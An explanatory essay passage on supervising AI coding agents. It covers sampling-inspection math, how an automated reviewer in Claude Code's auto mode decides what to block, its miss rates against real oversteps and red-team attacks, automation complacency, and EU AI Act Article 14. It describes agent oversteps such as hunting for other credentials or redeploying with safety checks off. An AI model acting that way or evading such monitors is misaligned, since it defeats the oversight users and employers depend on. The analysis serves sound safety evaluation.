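Dodge's formula assumes that the inspector makes no mistakes. *An investigation of the effects of two types of inspector error* points out that the classical sampling plans make the same assumption, although a real inspector can reject a good item or accept a bad one.

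This assumption matters most when quality is poor. If 10% of items are defective, an inspector who misses half of them lets through about 16 times as many defective items as a perfect one. Each missed defect reaches the customer and counts towards the run of good items that allows less inspection. Similarly, if a programmer approves an agent's mistakes without noticing them, the agent would get less supervision. Her employer would need to plant test items to find out how far to trust her runs of approvals.

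The plan is also a poor defence against rare disasters. If one action in 2,000 is harmful, 50 good ones in a row will occur about 98% of the time, so such a run is little evidence of safety. The inspector would be checking only one action in ten for nearly all of the time, and about 90% of the harmful actions would go ahead even if the inspector caught every one they checked. The plan would be better suited to common, minor faults, such as badly written tests.

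Dodge also assumed a constant defect rate. Under that assumption, a perfect inspector using the settings above would leave at most about 2.2% of items defective. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan still guarantees a limit if the rate varies, but in this example the limit rises to 15%. Defects would reach that limit only if quality fell exactly when inspection relaxed and recovered when full inspection resumed.

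A more realistic danger for someone using an AI agent is that an update makes the agent worse. A perfect inspector who checks one action in ten would let through nine bad ones, on average, before finding the first. The user could prevent most of these misses by going back to checking every action after each update, without waiting to find a bad one.

### How Anthropic's automated reviewer decides

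Claude Code's auto mode also uses risk to decide which actions to check. Without a check, the agent can read and search files, and edit files inside the project, where the user can later review the changes. Narrow permission rules that the user has set still apply. The automated reviewer checks most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

As Anthropic describes it, the reviewer first makes a quick judgement that errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, a slower step reasons about the case and may allow it. In Anthropic's tests, the quick judgement alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions, and adding the slower step reduced this to 0.4%. But the share of real oversteps that the reviewer missed rose from 6.6% to 17%, which Anthropic accepted in return for far fewer interruptions.

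The reviewer has more than twenty default rules for what to block. They cover actions that destroy data or send it outside the company, weaken security, rely on untrusted code or services, or bypass checks on shared systems. For example, the reviewer should block an agent that searches for other credentials after a login fails, or one that repeats a failed deployment with the safety check switched off. The reviewer doesn't see the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into a bad decision.

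When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent usually tries a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If the agent is running unattended, it stops instead.

False alarms alone should seldom bring back the prompts. At a rate of 0.4%, twenty false alarms would take about 5,000 actions on average, although several could come together if the agent kept trying variations of a harmless command. A user who starts getting prompts again therefore has good reason to read them. But actions the reviewer wrongly allows don't count towards either limit, so the user may get no prompts in a session where the reviewer is failing.

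Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of coding sessions, and Anthropic used some of those that got past the reviewer to strengthen it. According to Anthropic, the miss rate across the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so neither figure is an estimate of how often the reviewer fails in ordinary work.

### What the flagged sessions can show

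Anthropic compared flagged sessions and found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of the manually approved ones and 2.4% of those in auto mode, which seems to show that auto mode also prevents harm in practice. The grading scale ran from 0, for a fully reversible action in the user's own workspace, to 10, for irreversible harm to a whole company. Harm counted as serious from 7 upwards, a level that includes deleting rows from a live database. Anthropic found a gap between the two groups at every severity level it tested.

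Some of that gap could be because users keep manual approval for riskier work. Kunsman does this for live infrastructure, and Anthropic recommends it for high-stakes changes there. Manual approval could then have a worse record even if it were just as safe for any given task.

The way the safety systems flag sessions could also create a gap between two equally safe modes. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, 63 of which contain serious harm, and the systems flag all 63. If they flag 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions in total, 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions will contain serious harm, compared with 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions. This might happen if the systems often flagged auto mode sessions in which the reviewer had blocked something. Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions its systems flagged in each mode, or why.

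The grading may have counted against manual approval too. An agent might propose deleting old records, and a user who hadn't asked for this might approve it after careful thought. If the deletion did serious damage, the grader could count it as harm she hadn't explicitly requested, even though she had deliberately consented.

However, Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than it did under the previous default. If auto mode sessions also contain more actions, each session has more opportunities for harm, so auto mode's advantage per action could be larger than the figures show.

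Anthropic could settle most of these questions by randomly assigning new users to auto mode or manual approval and comparing the harm in all their sessions, flagged or not. For now, the session data add only modest support to the experiment with paid testers. Together they are good evidence that auto mode is safer than approving prompts by reflex, but neither compares auto mode with someone who carefully reviews twenty risky requests a day.

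### Complacency about the automated reviewer

An automated reviewer is itself a reliable system that people may stop checking. Vorwerck's interviewees already supervise their agents less closely. Zhou usually runs three or four sessions at once and checks in when necessary, and Magnussen says employees no longer have to monitor their agents for hours. This may be a sensible use of their time, but people in the 1993 flight simulation missed most failures under similar conditions, when they had other work to do and the automation's performance never changed.

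Users might also give an agent more dangerous work because they trust the reviewer to stop mistakes. If the reviewer blocks 89% of harmful actions and a careless user would have stopped 14%, the share that goes ahead falls from 86% to 11%. The agent would have to attempt nearly eight times as many harmful actions before the user was worse off. For a careful user who would have stopped 80%, it would take less than twice as many.

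Those figures come from the experiment. If the reviewer misses 17% of harmful actions, as it did with the real oversteps, the careless user would be worse off once harmful attempts rose about fivefold, and the careful user once they rose about 20%. Giving an agent access to live systems for the first time could easily increase harmful attempts by more than 20%.

An employer can limit this risk with some protections that don't depend on the reviewer. Nuro's engineers, for example, use their settings to forbid the most dangerous commands. Random audits of allowed actions would also help, especially if the auditors share their findings with users. People tend to check automation more carefully after seeing it fail, and an audit can show them a failure before it causes a disaster.

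### What does Article 14 require?

The EU's AI Act doesn't set a number of approvals. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the Act's rule on human oversight, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context in which people use it. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible for oversight must be able to:

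- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for unexpected behavior
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it safely.

None of this requires a person to approve every action. A system that sends a few serious decisions to someone with the time and information to judge them arguably provides better oversight than one that sends hundreds of prompts. An automated reviewer could be one of the built-in measures but could not replace human oversight, because the article requires oversight by "natural persons".

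The requirement on automation bias is rather weak, because people need only be able to remain aware of the tendency, and awareness may not change what they do. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely than others to approve actions without close review.

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can exempt police, border, migration and asylum authorities if they consider the rule disproportionate. If each person misses half of the false matches, and their mistakes are independent, a quarter will get past both. The share will be higher if both tend to trust the system in the same cases.

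These rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them until 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Many of the Act's high-risk obligations had been due to apply from August 2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper, which lists employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement among the Annex III areas. The rules would probably cover an agent that screens job applicants, but not the programmer's coding agent.

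Systems already in use when the rules take effect must comply only if their design later changes significantly, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private employer who installs an applicant-screening system before December 2027 could therefore keep using it without these protections as long as its design doesn't change significantly.
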